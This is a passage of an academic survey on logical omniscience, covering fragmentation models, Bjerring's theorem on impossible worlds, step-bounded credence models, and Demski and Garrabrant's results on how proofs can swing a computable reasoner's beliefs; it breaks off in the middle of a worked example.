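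### Doubt about what a sentence means

We don't simply observe that people have credences below 1 in logical truths. *Logical omniscience* (Schwarz 2026) points out that "credence" is a technical term, and that the facts to be explained are things people say and do, such as saying "I don't know the 12th digit of pi" or complaining about correct change after miscounting it. What people say can mislead. A man walking outside in a T-shirt may say he doesn't know whether it is warmer than 50 degrees Fahrenheit, although he is sure that it is warmer than 10 degrees Celsius, which is the same temperature. He knows how warm it is, but not which temperature "50 degrees Fahrenheit" picks out.

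Stalnaker treats ignorance of mathematics the same way. In Soysal's example, Ola seems not to know that 5,801 is prime. On Stalnaker's account, she doesn't know that the sentence "5,801 is prime" expresses the necessary truth. This fact about language could have been different, since people could have used "5,801" for some other number, so possible worlds can differ over it.

If the meaning of "or" can vary between worlds, all eight rows of the table for A, B and "A or B" are possible again. The row where A is true and both B and "A or B" are false fits no possible world if "or" keeps its actual meaning, but it does fit a world where people use "or" to mean "and". Other changes of meaning produce the other forbidden rows. A person can therefore spread her credence over assignments that break the truth tables without giving any to an impossible world.

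This view requires Pettigrew's student's doubt to be about words, but she understands every word of Peirce's law. Stalnaker himself saw a further difficulty. Suppose someone knows that each axiom of a system of logic expresses a necessary truth, and that the system's rules lead from such sentences only to others that do. These facts about words imply that every theorem also expresses a necessary truth. If she believes whatever her beliefs imply, she knows this about all the theorems, including those that nobody has yet proved.

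### Minds in separate parts

Stalnaker answered that a person can have several states of belief at once, each guiding her in different circumstances. Lewis gives an example from his own life in *Logic for Equivocators* (1982). He once believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran east-west, that a nearby railroad ran north-south, and that the two were parallel, each to within 20 degrees. The three beliefs are inconsistent, but he never believed all three together. One fragment of his beliefs contained the direction of the street, another contained the direction of the railroad, and both contained the claim that they were parallel. When he combined the fragments, he concluded that both ran roughly northeast-southwest.

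Lewis was inclined to think that each fragment of a person's beliefs obeys classical logic without restriction. If so, a person can miss a conclusion only when it depends on premises from different fragments. This is a serious limit, because a mathematician can join a finite list of axioms with "and" and believe the result as one claim. The fragment that contains this claim then also contains every consequence of the axioms.

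### A decision theory for divided minds

Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, turn the idea into a theory of rational choice. They begin with Dr Watson, who has seconds to solve a hard logic problem before a bomb explodes. He learns that the answer is on a note within easy reach. Looking at the note is plainly rational, but on the standard theory he is already certain of the answer, so even the small effort of looking would be wasted.

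Elga and Rayo's main example is a crossword clue that asks for an English word ending in MT, with four blanks before those letters. Two people know the word "dreamt" and how to spell it, but only one fills it in. The other would use the word correctly in an essay and would say yes if asked whether "dreamt" ends in MT. She can use the information for those tasks but not for filling in the blanks. Elga and Rayo represent her with an access table, which gives a separate set of coherent credences for each kind of situation.

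| Situation | Credence that "dreamt" is an English word with that spelling |
|---|---|
| Working on the puzzle, with "dreamt" in mind | high |
| Working on the puzzle, without "dreamt" in mind | low |

In each situation, she should choose the option with the highest expected value according to the credences in that situation's row. For a person whose table has only one row, this rule is the standard theory. The low credence in the second row doesn't mean that she doubts the spelling. Elga and Rayo ascribe beliefs to her based on the whole table, by asking which beliefs would predict roughly the same behaviour across all her situations.

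A similar condition covers logic. When she is attending to certain sentences, her credences in that situation must follow the truth tables for "and", "or" and "not" as applied to those sentences. She may still give weight to worlds where these words behave differently in other sentences. She therefore respects each obvious implication in some situation, but she need not respect, in any one situation, everything that follows from a long chain of them.

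Thinking consists of moving attention from some sentences to others. Each move makes more information about the connectives available, and she conditionalizes every row of the table on it. Elga and Rayo illustrate this with a bet that Professor Moriarty arranges for Watson. It costs £5 and pays £100 if the following sentence is true, where S means that it is sunny and W that it is windy:

((S and not W) or S) and (not (W and S) and ((S and W) or W))

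The first half of the sentence amounts to S, the last part amounts to W, and the part between them denies that both are true. The whole sentence is therefore a contradiction, but Watson can't see this at a glance. Elga and Rayo construct a model in which Watson initially assigns credences to sentences as if they were independent tosses of a fair coin.

In this model, his credence in the whole sentence starts at 1/2. If he first attends to its two halves, it falls to 1/4, because both must be true. Splitting the second half in two leaves three parts and lowers his credence to 1/8. It stays there while he works out that the first part amounts to S and that the second rules out S and W both being true. It falls to 0 when he sees that the third part amounts to W. At 1/8 the bet seems to be worth £12.50, so he would buy it if he stopped before that last step.

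Watson can treat whether to continue the analysis as a choice like any other. If he has reached a credence of 1/8 and expects a full analysis to tell him whether the sentence is true, he has a 7/8 chance of saving £5, so the analysis is worth about £4.38 to him. Hacking's bettor reasoned the same way about her sum, but she was unsure which answer was right, whereas Watson's credences are over possible worlds that differ in how people use words.

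This difference helps with a problem that Elga and Rayo raise for credences over arbitrary assignments. Suppose a woman can press a piano key with the ring finger of her left hand. "Use the second finger from the left" and "use the fourth finger from the right" describe the same action, but some assignments make one sentence true and the other false. The two descriptions may therefore have different expected values, and the theorist needs a reason to use one description rather than the other. If options are sets of possible worlds, both descriptions pick out the same option, so they have the same expected value.

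Elga and Rayo acknowledge, using an example from Dogramaci, that their condition on logical competence is still too strict in some cases. A poker player has a credence of 4/52 in "the card is an ace", 13/52 in "the card is a heart", and 1/52 in both being true. The condition requires her credence in "the card is an ace or a heart" to be exactly 16/52, but many people would excuse a player who hadn't done the arithmetic. Elga and Rayo describe their condition as part of a toy model, and expect that an accurate account of what is obvious to people would be too messy to state concisely.

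### The missed checkmate

Schwarz tests these ideas on a mistake that doesn't involve words. A poor chess player makes a move that lets her opponent force checkmate in two. Someone explains afterwards that the opponent could move a bishop, that she would then have two possible replies, and that each would allow checkmate. She learns no new facts from this explanation. She already knew how every piece could move, but she hadn't put the facts together.

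A theorist who used impossible worlds to describe her mistake would say that she gave some credence to a position in which her move was safe. Schwarz asks what this position would be like. Perhaps the bishop cannot make its move, or perhaps the move is no threat. He finds no answer plausible, and none would reflect that she already had the information she needed.

A defender could copy the worlds that Halpern and Pucella designed for Alice, where ordinary arithmetic holds but some numbers have the wrong label. The corresponding chess world would contain the actual position, the usual legal moves and the false sentence "this move is safe". Giving weight to that world correctly predicts that the player will make the move and would bet on its safety. But the false sentence only restates her mistake, without explaining why she made it or why a hint about the bishop would have prevented it. The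 objection is therefore more damaging to anyone who uses impossible worlds to explain error than to Lipman, who uses them only to describe preferences.

Schwarz finds divided minds more promising, because they at least represent the failure to combine facts, but he thinks existing models are too crude. People can typically combine two or three facts and act on the result, but fail with seven or eight. A model that puts all eight facts in one fragment gives the person every consequence of them, while a model that puts each fact in its own fragment doesn't let her combine even two. A modeller could add a fragment for each pair or triple that she manages to combine, but this would only record which facts she combines, without explaining why she can't combine more.

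Schwarz argues that combining facts is only part of the difficulty. People store information in many formats, and they may find it too hard to convert it into the format they need or to find the relevant item. His example is explaining to his ten-year-old daughter why a number is divisible by 3 exactly when the sum of its digits is. A number with digits a and b is 10a + b, which equals 9a + (a + b), and 9a is always divisible by 3. She already knew each step and what the words meant, so the explanation only made explicit what she knew. Schwarz wants a theory of such cases that doesn't depend on how a mind stores its information, but he isn't sure that one exists.

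### Omniscience inside a single fragment

In *Fragmentation, metalinguistic ignorance, and logical omniscience*, Bjerring and Tang (2023) grant both of Stalnaker's moves and argue that they fail even together. Suppose that in one fragment a man knows that "it rains" and "if it rains, then AC Milan's game will be cancelled" both express truths. In the same fragment he knows modus ponens as a general rule about sentences: whenever "X" and "if X then Y" express truths, so does "Y". He also recognises that his two sentences fit the rule.

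Every world in the fragment is a possible world where all these facts hold. "AC Milan's game will be cancelled" therefore expresses a truth at each one, so he knows that it does. He can then use this sentence as a premise, and the same argument applies at each step. With a few premises and rules in one fragment, he knows everything that follows from them, even if the shortest proof has thousands of steps.

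Stalnaker's defender could divide the mind so finely that no fragment contains both the premises and the rule. Bjerring and Tang reply that nothing would then guarantee that the man draws even the simple conclusion about the football match. The defender could instead say that the man knows the rule in general but not that it applies in a particular case. People often fail to see that a complicated formula is an instance of a rule because they don't grasp the formula's form. But the man understands his sentences, and Bjerring and Tang ask what else could prevent him from seeing that the rule applies.

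Pettigrew can avoid this result by replying that knowing a truth table rules out nothing until a person applies it to particular sentences. The worlds open to that person may be impossible, and at an impossible world, unlike a possible one, the general rule can hold alongside an exception to it. The objection therefore depends on the restriction to possible worlds that distinguishes Stalnaker's position.

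Elga and Rayo's condition covers only the sentences a person has in mind, and their coin-toss model proves that someone can satisfy it without being omniscient. But Watson cannot be certain, in any row of his table, that "and", "or" and "not" always obey their truth tables. If he were, he would immediately see through Moriarty's sentence in the situation that row describes. First-year logic students learn these general facts, and Bjerring and Tang consider it arbitrary to deny that any fragment can contain them.

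Elga and Rayo could reply as they do about the logician Gottlob Frege. He believed that every concept has an extension, the set of things that fall under it, until Bertrand Russell wrote to him in 1902 and showed that his system was inconsistent. Since the belief is necessarily false, Frege has no credence in it in any row of his table. Elga and Rayo instead take the belief to consist in what he was disposed to say and infer across many situations. A student's knowledge of the truth tables could similarly be her readiness to apply them to whatever sentences she considers. Bjerring and Tang discuss a similar proposal and answer that she can also know the rule as a fact about sentences. It is hard to deny that a student who has just read the rule in a textbook knows it in this way, yet on the model she must be less than certain of it even while she is reading.

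### Limits on computation

Soysal keeps Stalnaker's account of mathematical sentences but thinks that division is the wrong explanation for most ignorance of mathematics. When Ola tries to prove a theorem, she may have all the axioms and rules written in front of her, and working on that one task doesn't make her forget them. A chess player doesn't stop knowing the position while she looks for a winning move.

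*Fragmentation and Representation Processing* makes a related point using a machine Stalnaker invented. One component detects whether a first number is odd or even, and another does the same for a second number. Their states together determine whether the sum is odd, but the machine can't act on this until someone adds a third component that compares them. Stalnaker offered the machine in support of fragmentation, but the article attributes the limitation to how a system processes its representations, which need not involve separate states of belief.

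Soysal proposes that to know a theorem, a person must have information that implies it is true and an algorithm that reliably lets her act on its truth within some limit on time, attention and energy. This offers an answer to Schwarz's complaint, since combining two facts may fall within the limit while combining eight exceeds it.

The account has the odd consequence that Ola knows the proposition that the axioms and the theorem are both true, although she doesn't know the theorem. That proposition is true in exactly the worlds where the axioms are true, so it is the same proposition as the axioms, which she knows. Soysal accepts this and denies that the sentence "Ola knows the axioms and the theorem" reports her knowledge of that proposition. For a theory of credence, a larger gap is that Soysal's account covers only knowledge and belief. It implies that someone who has no quick way to find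 a digit of pi doesn't know the digit, but it doesn't specify how confident that person should be about what the digit is.

### What credence in a digit of pi would be

The usual price of a ticket that pays $10 if a remote digit of pi is a 7 is $1, which reflects a credence of 1/10. If that digit is the same at every possible world, a defender of this view has to explain where the credence comes from.

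Elga and Rayo's model can assign credence 1/10 to each possible value of the digit. It treats the truth values of the ten sentences "the digit is 0" to "the digit is 9" as independent coin tosses. If it is obvious to the bettor that exactly one of these sentences is true, only ten equally likely cases remain. This requires extending what counts as obvious from the connectives to decimal notation.

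If the digit is really a 3, "the digit is 7" is true only at worlds where the sentence means something else, perhaps because people there write "7" for the number three. A ticket that paid according to the digit itself would pay nothing at any possible world, so the ticket must pay according to what its wording means at each world. But the bettor has no ordinary doubt about what "7" or "pi" means. If the row that guides her bet included the definition of pi and the general rules of arithmetic, then by Bjerring and Tang's argument she would be certain of the digit.

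Soares and Fallenstein's box presents the same problem, but it doesn't depend on the observer misunderstanding any words. An observer who knows the machine but hasn't traced the ball's path would bet at even odds on its exit, although the machine, its starting state and the laws that govern it determine that exit. To represent her bet, a row of her access table must give weight to worlds where some of those facts are different, even if she has the blueprint in front of her. Soysal could say that the observer has all the facts and lacks only the computation, but then her even odds don't come from weights on worlds. Schwarz's approach allows for this, since a credence of 1/2 could simply summarise how she bets. The theory of storage and retrieval would then have to explain why she bets that way, and he is not sure anyone can provide that theory.

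## Whether there is a stable middle between all of logic and none

A student who is unsure of a long tautology is usually quite sure that "A and B" implies A. Impossible worlds would describe her well if some could make the tautology false but none could make "A and B" true and A false. Bjerring quotes a letter to Graham Priest in which David Lewis said he reasoned about subtly impossible situations, but rejected suppositions that soon led to blatant impossibilities. Lewis added that he didn't understand the distinction between subtle and blatant impossibilities.

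Bjerring proved in 2013 that if worlds are maximal, there is no such distinction to draw. No collection of worlds meets all three of these conditions:

- At least one world is impossible, meaning that its sentences can't all be true together by the truth tables.
- Every world is maximal.
- No world contains an obvious contradiction.

His definition of "obvious" starts from a person who knows the rules of inference and never misses what follows by one use of a rule, but may miss what takes two. A set of sentences is obviously inconsistent if she can derive some sentence and its negation from it in at most one step. It is subtly inconsistent if deriving such a pair takes more than one step.

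For example, the sentences A, "if A then B" and "not B" are obviously inconsistent, because one use of modus ponens yields B. The sentences A, B, "if A then (if B then C)" and "not C" are subtly inconsistent, because reaching C takes two uses.

### How a hidden contradiction brings an obvious one with it

Someone might believe that if it is Sunday, then if it is raining, the museum is crowded, without noticing that this is inconsistent with a rainy Sunday when the museum is not crowded. To represent this oversight, a theorist might look for a maximal world that contains only this subtle mistake. But a maximal world must also include either "if it is raining, the museum is crowded" or its negation.

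| "If B then C" at this world | Sentences true there that clash | The one step that exposes the clash |
|---|---|---|
| true | B, "if B then C", "not C" | infer C |
| false | A, "if A then (if B then C)", "not (if B then C)" | infer "if B then C" |

Either way, the world contains an obvious contradiction.

Skipper and Bjerring explain in *Bayesianism for non-ideal agents* why the same thing happens with longer proofs. Suppose some premises are true at a maximal world, but a conclusion that follows from them is false there. The conclusion has a proof in which every line is either a premise or follows from earlier lines by one simple step. Since the last line is false at the world, the proof has a first false line. That line isn't a premise, because the premises are true, so it follows in one step from earlier lines, all of which are true. The world therefore contains an obvious error at that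 line, however long the proof is.

Bjerring's own argument uses truth tables instead of proofs. He defines the other connectives from "not" and "if". A world is then classical if exactly one of X and "not X" is true for every X, and "if X then Y" is true exactly when X is false or Y is true. An impossible maximal world must break one of these two rules. If it breaks the rule for "not", it makes both X and "not X" true. If it breaks the rule for "if", either it makes X, "if X then Y" and "not Y" all true, or it makes "not (if X then Y)" true along with "not X" or Y. In the first case, one use of modus ponens gives a contradiction. The second case needs one use of a rule for inferring both X and "not Y" from "not (if X then Y)".

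The ban still excludes every impossible world if "obvious" is defined more broadly, because a ban on contradictions derivable within five steps also covers those derivable within one. Bjerring expects similar results for stronger logics. First-order logic has proof systems in which modus ponens is the only rule, so the line-by-line argument works there too, as long as a false axiom counts as an obvious error.

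One might object that a single step isn't obvious when its sentences are a million symbols long. Bjerring replies that length is a poor guide to obviousness. "Not A, and A, and A, and A" can go on for pages and remain obviously false, while some much shorter contradictions are puzzling. A limit on length would also demand too much of a reasoner. If worlds could break the truth tables only at sentences with more than 300 connectives, every tautology with 300 or fewer would be true at every world, although some have truth tables far too large for anyone to work through.

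### Worlds that leave sentences undecided

The proof assumes that the world makes either "if B then C" or its negation true. This assumption can fail in a partial world, where some sentence and its negation are both untrue.

Suppose we exclude worlds with obvious contradictions, meaning those that can be derived in at most two steps. Consider a world where A, "if A then B", "if B then C", "if C then D" and "not D" are true, but B and C are undecided. This world is allowed, because deriving a contradiction takes three uses of modus ponens. If B were true, it would take two, and if B were false, it would take one. So the world is allowed only because it leaves B undecided, even though B follows in one step from A and "if A then B".

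In *Non-Ideal Epistemic Spaces*, Bjerring (2010) develops a model with impossible worlds in which every sentence with a sufficiently short proof is true in every world, so that people are certain of simple tautologies. He also excludes any world from which a short proof leads to a contradiction. But the model has to keep what he calls defective worlds, such as one where "A and B" is true and A is undecided.

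For credences, this model stops a person from rejecting an obvious consequence of what she believes, but it doesn't require her to accept that consequence, which a theorist would also want. No world makes both "A and B" and "not A" true, so her credences in those two sentences can't add up to more than 1. But she may have credence 0.9 in "A and B", 0.1 in "not A" and 0 in A. Bjerring concludes that the model can't capture even the inference from "A and B" to A.

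If defective worlds are also banned, so that every world contains whatever follows in one step from what it already contains, the line-by-line argument applies again, this time without needing maximality. When a world contains the premises but not the conclusion, the first missing line of the proof follows in one step from lines that are present, so the world should have contained it. Bjerring found that an early model of Jago's, which also used partial worlds, had this problem. Once the agent had rules for reasoning about undecided sentences, a few steps were enough to eliminate every world that wasn't logically consistent.

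Partial worlds are also suited to modelling someone who has never thought about A, but Bjerring suggests that the modeller can handle many such cases by leaving A out of the language. That would not help with someone who has considered and understands B but hasn't inferred it from A and "if A then B".

### An error with no definite place

The line-by-line argument resembles the paradox of the heap. Removing one grain of sand never seems to stop a heap from being a heap, yet removing enough grains does. Similarly, a competent person never seems to miss any single simple step, yet she misses conclusions that take many such steps to reach.

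In 2013 Jago proposed treating the two puzzles alike. He accepted that anyone who is not logically omniscient misses some trivial consequence of what she knows, but argued that it is always indeterminate which one. On his view people may assert only what is determinately true, so nobody may say of a particular consequence that she has missed it. In his models, it is vague which worlds are possible for her.

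If the boundary around the worlds that are possible for a person is vague, that explains why each step of a proof seems safe when the whole proof is not. But unless she is logically omniscient, some worlds inside the boundary will contain an obvious error however we make it precise. The proposal therefore mainly changes how we can describe her mistakes.

Jago's view also has trouble with oversights that seem definite, such as when Christensen's Kelly fails to connect the bear cub with danger. On this view, nobody could correctly assert that Kelly knows the two facts and has missed the conclusion. Jago would have to say that what she knows is unsettled, although nothing in the example suggests this.

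### Obvious errors that are few or unlikely

A theorist could instead allow worlds to contain some obvious errors but limit how many. Bjerring (2010) counts two contradictions as independent if they have no atom in common, and considers allowing each world only one independent contradiction. But different worlds may contain different contradictions, so for any A and B there will still be a world where "A and B" is true and A is false. A person could therefore know "A and B" without knowing A.

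He also considers confining all the errors to sentences built from a fixed list of atoms. A person would then know every tautology that uses none of those atoms but might miss the simplest inferences about sentences that use them, so the proposal has both of the problems the theorist was trying to avoid.

Bjerring judges these proposals by what is true at every world, which is the right test for knowledge. Credences also depend on how much weight each world gets, so a cap on errors does constrain them. Suppose each world gets at most one of ten tautologies wrong, and the tautologies have no atoms in common. A person's doubts about the ten can then add up to no more than 1. She couldn't have credence 0.8 in each, because ten doubts of 0.2 add up to 2. This constraint is odd, however, because her doubts about one subject would limit how much she could doubt an unrelated one.

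It seems more natural to allow every error but treat each as unlikely. Putting 100 "nots" in front of "A or not A" gives a tautology, because the "nots" cancel in pairs. Suppose a woman gives weight 0.005 to each of 100 worlds in which one of those "nots" is evaluated wrongly and every other step follows the truth tables. She gives the remaining 0.5 to classical worlds.

She is competent but not logically omniscient, since she is 99.5% confident of each step but has a credence of only 0.5 in the whole sentence. When she checks a step, she removes the world that gets it wrong and scales up the other weights. Her credence rises to 0.5/0.75, or about 0.67, after 50 steps and to 1 after all 100.

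This doesn't contradict Bjerring's theorem, because each of the 100 impossible worlds contains an obvious error. But it shows that a prior can limit the weight of worlds with such errors without excluding them. Suppose that, for each compound sentence, the assignments that break the truth table for its main connective have a total weight of at most e. An assignment can make a tautology false only by breaking the table for one of its connectives, so a tautology with k connectives has a credence of at least 1 − ke. If e is 0, the person is truth-functionally omniscient. If e is larger, she may have more doubt, and may doubt long tautologies more than short ones.

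The bound still has a drawback, which is that it depends on a tautology's length and not on how hard it is to recognise. If e is 0.0001, a tautology with 300 connectives must have credence of at least 0.97, even if nobody could verify it in a lifetime. For someone to have credence 0.5 in it, there must be at least one of those 300 places where the worlds that break the table have a total weight of at least 1/600. Many people would think such a small doubt about a simple step reasonable. The dominance arguments don't determine how large e should be, so a theorist who recommends a value needs some other reason for it.

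### Worlds that follow a weaker logic

Some theorists require impossible worlds to obey a logic weaker than classical logic, such as intuitionistic logic, in which neither "X or not X" nor Peirce's law is a general law. With such worlds, Pettigrew's student could doubt Peirce's law.

That success depends partly on the choice of example. Suppose her next exercise is "if (if p then (if q then r)), then (if (if p then q) then (if p then r))". This is a law of intuitionistic logic, so it would be true at all of her worlds, and she would have to be certain of it before drawing up its eight-row table. She would also have to be certain of every other intuitionistic law, however long. As Skipper and Bjerring argue, this replaces one kind of omniscience with another. People's ability to reason in intuitionistic logic is limited, just as it is in classical logic.

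A different weakening gives up modus ponens. In 1984 the computer scientist Hector Levesque described belief using situations that can make a sentence true, false, both or neither. "And" and "or" still combine sentences in the familiar way, and "if A then B" means "not A or B". If a situation makes A both true and false, it makes "not A" true, and therefore "if A then B" true, whether or not B is true. Someone can therefore believe A and "if A then B" without believing B.

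She still has to accept every rearrangement of "and" and "or" that the weaker logic allows. If thirty claims of the form "X or Y", each with its own two atoms, are joined with "and", the result is equivalent to a list of 2^30 alternatives, more than a billion, one for each way of choosing an atom from every claim. She would have to give both versions the same credence, yet she might fail to see that B follows from A and "if A then B". Ordinary people find nearly the opposite: the inference to B is easy and the equivalence is hard.

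Skipper and Bjerring think weaker logics rest on the wrong explanation of why people miss theorems. Most people who miss a theorem accept the rules needed to prove it but run out of time, memory or patience. A weaker logic better describes someone who doubts a logical law, like the people in Williams's story who disagree about "L or not L". Even then, the description would have to allow for her mistakes in the logic she accepts.

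### Counting the steps a person can take

Skipper and Bjerring accept that there is no stable middle among kinds of world. They let any incomplete or inconsistent list of sentences count as an impossible world and represent competence by what a person can infer next. They had already used this approach for belief and knowledge, and their paper extends it to credences.

The theorist first chooses a set of inference rules and a number n, which represents how many steps the person can carry out. The model calculates credences from the weights of worlds in the usual way and adds three definitions:

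- **n-entailment.** A list of sentences n-entails X if someone can infer X from it with at most n uses of the rules.

- **n-expansion.** An n-expansion of an impossible world is an impossible world that keeps every sentence on the original list and adds only sentences that the original list n-entails. A classical world has no n-expansion except itself, since everything that follows from it is already true there.
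- **n-step reasoning.** The person replaces each world with one of its n-expansions, which takes over the original world's weight.

Even if X 1-entails Y and Y 1-entails Z, X may not 1-entail Z, because deriving Z from X can take two steps. A person can therefore be competent at each step without being omniscient.

Here is an example in which modus ponens is the only rule.

| World | Weight | What is true at the start | Added within one step | Added within two steps |
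|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | A, "if A then B", "if B then C" | B | B, C |
| 2 | 0.2 | the same three sentences and "not C" | B | B, C |
| 3 | 0.3 | a classical world where A, B and C are false | nothing | nothing |

At the start, the person has credence 0.7 in A and 1 in both conditionals, since a conditional with a false first part is true at world 3. But she has credence 0 in B and in C, while a coherent reasoner would have at least 0.7 in each. One step raises her credence in B to 0.7, and a second does the same for C. If n is 1, her credence in C stays at 0.

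Skipper and Bjerring prove that if X n-entails Y, some n-step reasoning will make an agent at least as confident of Y as she was of X. She only has to add Y to every world where X is true. She can become certain of any tautology provable from no premises within n steps in the same way. They also replace the usual formula for conditional credence, because "A and B" may be missing from a world where A and B are both true. Credence in A given B is now the weight of the worlds where both are true, divided by the weight of the worlds where B is true. If A n-entails B, she can reason her way to credence 1 in B given A.

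These definitions also have a weakness, which is that reasoning can never lower her credence in an ordinary sentence about the world, because an expansion never removes a sentence. After two steps in the example, she has credence 0.7 in C but still has credence 0.5 in "not C", which is true at worlds 2 and 3. World 2 keeps its weight even though she has derived an explicit contradiction there. In the same way, Dr Watson could become certain that Moriarty's sentence is false without becoming any less confident that it is true.

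The obvious repair is to remove a world when she finds both a sentence and its negation there. Removing world 2 and dividing the other weights by 0.8 gives her coherent credences of 0.625 in A, B and C and 0.375 in "not C". With this repair, the model resembles Pettigrew's, on which reasoning rules worlds out, but it also specifies how much reasoning she must do before a world is ruled out.

Francesco Berto and Jago object that the model describes what a person can infer but not what she should. Doing nothing always counts as a way of spending n steps, so the model never requires her to improve her credences. Skipper and Bjerring reply that if people are obliged to do only what they can, describing their abilities at least shows the limits of their obligations. They also doubt that a formal theory should tell people which inferences to make, and cite Harman's point that people should avoid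 cluttering their minds with trivial conclusions. Pettigrew's comparison of the expected gain with the effort could supply such advice, but it isn't part of the model.

The number n is also a rough measure of ability. It fits Schwarz's observation that people can combine two or three facts but not eight. But a proof can be short and still hard to find. If ten inferences are available at every step, there are 10^20 sequences of twenty steps, and perhaps only a few of them reach the conclusion. The number n also limits the length of each derivation, not the total work, so a one-step expansion can add a thousand separate consequences. Skipper and Bjerring say that the choice of measure matters little for their purposes and that a theorist could use time instead. The choice would matter a great deal to anyone trying to predict what a particular person will miss.

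### Which positions the result affects

Bjerring's theorem favors the view that every world must obey logic, because it shows that classical worlds are the only maximal ones without obvious errors. It would follow that a rational person must give all her weight to classical worlds only if she had to give none to worlds with obvious errors, and a critic of omniscience can deny that.

Garber's worlds obey the truth tables, so the theorem about connectives doesn't affect them, but the line-by-line argument limits what he can add. Suppose he required certainty about every one-step entailment and also required entailment to be transitive. A scientist would then have to be certain of "H entails E" whenever a proof leads from H to E, since she could use "and" to keep the earlier lines and take one step at a time. Lipman's agents face a similar problem because the implications they recognise must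 also be transitive. An agent who recognises every simple step therefore recognises everything that a series of such steps can reach.

The theorem doesn't affect Hintikka's urn models either, since they also obey the truth tables. A single inference step can expose their errors about "every" and "some", but only in sentences with deeply nested quantifiers. Hintikka can call these errors subtle if nesting is what makes an inference hard. Jago's examples of theorems with little nesting in their statements but enormous proofs are a good reason to doubt this.

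Hacking avoids the result by rejecting the assumption that people know whatever follows by modus ponens from what they know. Pettigrew avoids it if knowing a rule excludes an assignment only once the person has applied the rule to the sentences in question. Both must therefore let obvious errors remain possible until the person has ruled them out. Those who count every assignment as a world accept such errors from the start and have to rely on the weights to make them rare. Logical induction avoids the result because it doesn't derive its prices from worlds and doesn't require any particular price to respect even a one-step inference on a given day.

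Stalnaker admits no impossible worlds, but Bjerring and Tang's objection to him also relies on a chain of simple steps. Elga and Rayo stop the chain by applying their condition only to the sentences a person has in mind, much as Skipper and Bjerring stop it by counting the steps.

The theorem is not in doubt, so the dispute is about which of its conditions to give up, and the choice depends partly on how people reason. A fixed limit of n steps implies that someone can keep her full confidence through n steps, with no guarantee about step n + 1. If each error gets a small weight, her doubts can build up gradually as a proof grows longer. Jago's view implies that she will miss something along the way but that no test could establish which step it was. An experimenter could give people short and long chains of simple inferences, record their confidence in each intermediate line and see which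 pattern appears. The results would help to choose between descriptions of ordinary reasoners, but neither they nor any of these models would determine how much weight an ideally rational prior should give to a broken truth table.

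## Whether a reasoner can learn from proofs without its beliefs swinging for ever

A reasoner that gives weight to impossible worlds can start out ignorant of logic, and proofs are supposed to reduce that ignorance. When the reasoner proves a theorem, it removes the worlds where the theorem is false and scales up the weights of the rest. But researchers in agent foundations have found that a reasoner that learns this way can swing for ever between believing and disbelieving a statement, even if every proof is correct.

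### A prior without a correct hypothesis

Such swings also occur in ordinary learning when none of the reasoner's hypotheses is true. Suppose a coin is fair, but a reasoner considers only two hypotheses, that it lands heads two times in three and that it lands heads one time in three. Each head doubles the odds on the first hypothesis (the credence in it divided by the credence in its negation), and each tail halves them. In an endless run of tosses, heads will sometimes be far ahead of tails and sometimes far behind, so the reasoner keeps moving between near-certainty in one false hypothesis and near-certainty in the other.

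In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) argue that limited reasoners are in this position about mathematics. No program can compute credences that respect every consequence of arithmetic, so a computable prior contains no correct hypothesis. They conclude that a reasoner's beliefs "wildly oscillate" as it conditionalizes on more theorems. They compare probability to a scale with worlds as weights, and logic to a tree that never stops growing. A reasoner who doesn't know what a hypothesis implies can't tell how much credit it deserves for its predictions, and so can't tell where to put the weights.

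An assignment is correct if it labels every theorem of arithmetic true and every refutable sentence false. Demski's post *Is logic epistemically appropriate?* states that any computable prior gives the correct assignments a total weight of zero.

To see why, suppose the correct assignments had some positive total weight w. Let the reasoner learn, one by one, which sentences are theorems and which are refutable. The total weight of the assignments that fit everything learned so far falls towards w, so the correct ones' share of it grows and eventually passes one half. The reasoner then has credence above one half in every theorem and below one half in every refutable sentence. A program could use these credences to sort provable sentences from refutable ones. No program can do that, for the same reason that none can compute coherent credences about arithmetic.

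This doesn't make the reasoner certain of a contradiction, since each theorem can have a high credence even if the whole infinite list has credence zero. It also doesn't prove that the reasoner's beliefs will swing. Someone who is sure that a coin is fair gives weight zero to every endless sequence of tosses, yet her credence in heads on the next toss stays at one half. Demski and Garrabrant make an exception for a sensible prior over a restricted domain. Whether beliefs swing therefore depends on the prior and on how the reasoner updates on a proof.

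### Halving a credence with a trivial truth

The post *The Two-Update Problem, Part 2* considers the simplest prior, which gives every sentence credence 1/2, independently of the others. This prior spreads its weight equally over every assignment, including those that break the truth tables.

Suppose the reasoner learns that A implies "A or B". It removes half of the worlds where A is true, those where "A or B" is false, and keeps all the worlds where A is false. The odds on A fall from 1 to 1/2, so its credence falls to 1/3. Learning that A implies "A or C" halves the odds again, and after ten such theorems the credence in A is 1/1,025. Learning that "A and B" implies A doubles the odds instead, because it removes half of the worlds where A is false. There are always new sentences to use, so a list of trivial truths can move the credence as close to 0 or 1 as anyone likes. If no proof ever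 settles A, its credence depends on the order of the list.

In this example, the problem comes from learning only part of a truth table.

| What the reasoner has learned about "A or B" | Credence in A |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/2 |
| It is true if A is | 1/3 |
| It is also true if B is | 2/5 |
| It is false if A and B both are | 1/2 |

Once the reasoner has the whole truth table, its credence in A is back where it started. A prior restricted to classical worlds has every truth table built in, so these theorems would not affect it, though other theorems would.

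### Demski's trolling theorem

Demski's post *All Mathematicians are Trollable* describes a troll, who manipulates a mathematician's beliefs by choosing which proofs to show and in what order. The troll never says anything false. The simplest version of the result, which the post credits mainly to Garrabrant, applies to any reasoner that meets four conditions:

- A program can compute its credences.
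- Its credences are coherent, so they obey the truth tables.
- It doesn't give credence 0 to any theorem of arithmetic. Demski calls this weak non-dogmatism.
- It learns a theorem by conditionalizing on it.

Let X be any sentence with a credence strictly between 0 and 1. The troll can lower that credence in three steps.

1. Find a theorem T that has credence at most 1/2 given X. There must be one. Otherwise every theorem would have credence above 1/2 given X, and every refutable sentence would have credence below 1/2, because its negation is a theorem. A program could then sort the two kinds.
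2. Announce "if X then T". This is a theorem because T is.
3. Wait for the reasoner to remove the worlds where X is true and T is false. They hold at least half of the weight on X, so the odds on X fall by at least half.

Here is an example in which T has credence 1/6 given X.

| X | T | Weight before | Weight after learning "if X then T" |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| true | false | 0.5 | 0 |
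| false | true | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| false | false | 0.1 | 0.2 |

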